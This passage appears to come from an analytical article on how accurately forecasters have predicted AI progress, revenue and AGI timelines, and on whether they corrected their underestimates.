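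Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI revenue, which is a measure of real-world use. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high, but he considers it his only forecast that might be. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. These results, along with those for the share of work done with AI, don't fit a simple pattern in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what it will change.

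### Does the pattern survive scrutiny?

How accurate forecasts appear depends partly on which questions are asked. People who write forecasting questions prefer benchmarks that AI still fails, since nobody wants to predict a test that is already solved. A score of 2% can rise by 98 points but fall by only two, and the best score so far can't fall at all. Forecasts that underestimate progress can therefore be wrong by a wide margin, and people remember and write about those errors, even though the median forecast need not be too low. Michael Gilead's team studied a million forecasts and found that people overestimated the chances of technology events, probably because the questions were of a different kind.

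The results also aren't independent. Excluding the three close forecasts, 12 of the remaining 16 in the table were too slow. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too slow or too fast, at least 12 would be too slow about 4% of the time. But revenue and FrontierMath appear repeatedly, and the same models drove many of the other results. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the 16 forecasts provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and chance can't be ruled out.

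The pattern across years is better evidence for Todd. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021, and others did the same in his next contest, after seeing how wrong the first group had been. FRI's tournament participants underestimated it from 2022 to 2025, as did the LEAP panel in 2026. These periods overlap a little, but one lucky breakthrough can't explain all the underestimates. The main exception is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone and were roughly right on benchmarks.

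So Todd's claim holds for AI capabilities and company revenue, but "almost everyone was too slow about AI" is too broad, because forecasts about politics, public opinion and robotaxis don't show the same error. Some experts who spoke to Alexander don't think AI forecasting has a special problem.

### Why the forecasts missed

Reading benchmark scores on a linear scale can't be the main reason the forecasts missed, though Todd blames it for part of his own error. Cybench started at 35%, where the choice of scale makes little difference, and the median forecast was still off by 20 points. Revenue isn't a percentage, so the explanation doesn't apply to revenue forecasts. Even on a logit scale, FrontierMath scores rose about four times as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as in 2025.

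Caution about acceleration explains more of the errors. Todd's early forecasts, many of the AI Digest revenue forecasts and LEAP's time-horizon forecast all assumed slower growth than the recent trend. Extending that trend would have been more accurate in each case.

A poor choice of reference class is the explanation that best fits the missed forecasts about mathematics. Forecasters had no trend in solved Millennium problems to extend, only a record of what people had done unaided. A poor reference class could also explain why superforecasters, who are trained to start from past cases, did worse than experts on AI in 2022 but better on climate technology.

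However, a forecaster who is cautious about acceleration would make the same prediction there. Someone who says "technologies usually take longer than people think" may be using a bad reference class or distrusting a recent trend, and the probability alone doesn't show which. The written explanations might, and Murphy and colleagues have collected 1.7 million words of them from the LEAP panel. Somebody could use them to compare the people who cited base rates with those who cited recent trends.

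Bad luck may explain the misses in any one year. Models trained to reason step by step, which began appearing in late 2024, surprised many people. That one surprise could explain many of the misses in 2025 and 2026, but not those from 2021 to 2023.

### Did people correct their mistakes?

Many forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier, but often by too little. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in about one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. More than a year after the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2054 as the date for solving a famous maths problem.

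Superforecasters seem to have changed their views the most. In the 2022 tournament they expected much slower AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and it repeated the question nine months later. It reports that the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. These changes are small for a period with so many surprises, and about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

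Individuals sometimes corrected their mistakes faster. Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon has proved more accurate than the panel's forecast of three hours. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's estimate was much closer, at least on ForecastBench.

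But revising a forecast doesn't always improve it. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Lifland and colleagues report that by August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the end of 2025. Cotra seems to have overcorrected when she raised her time-horizon forecast in March.

The next large set of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.
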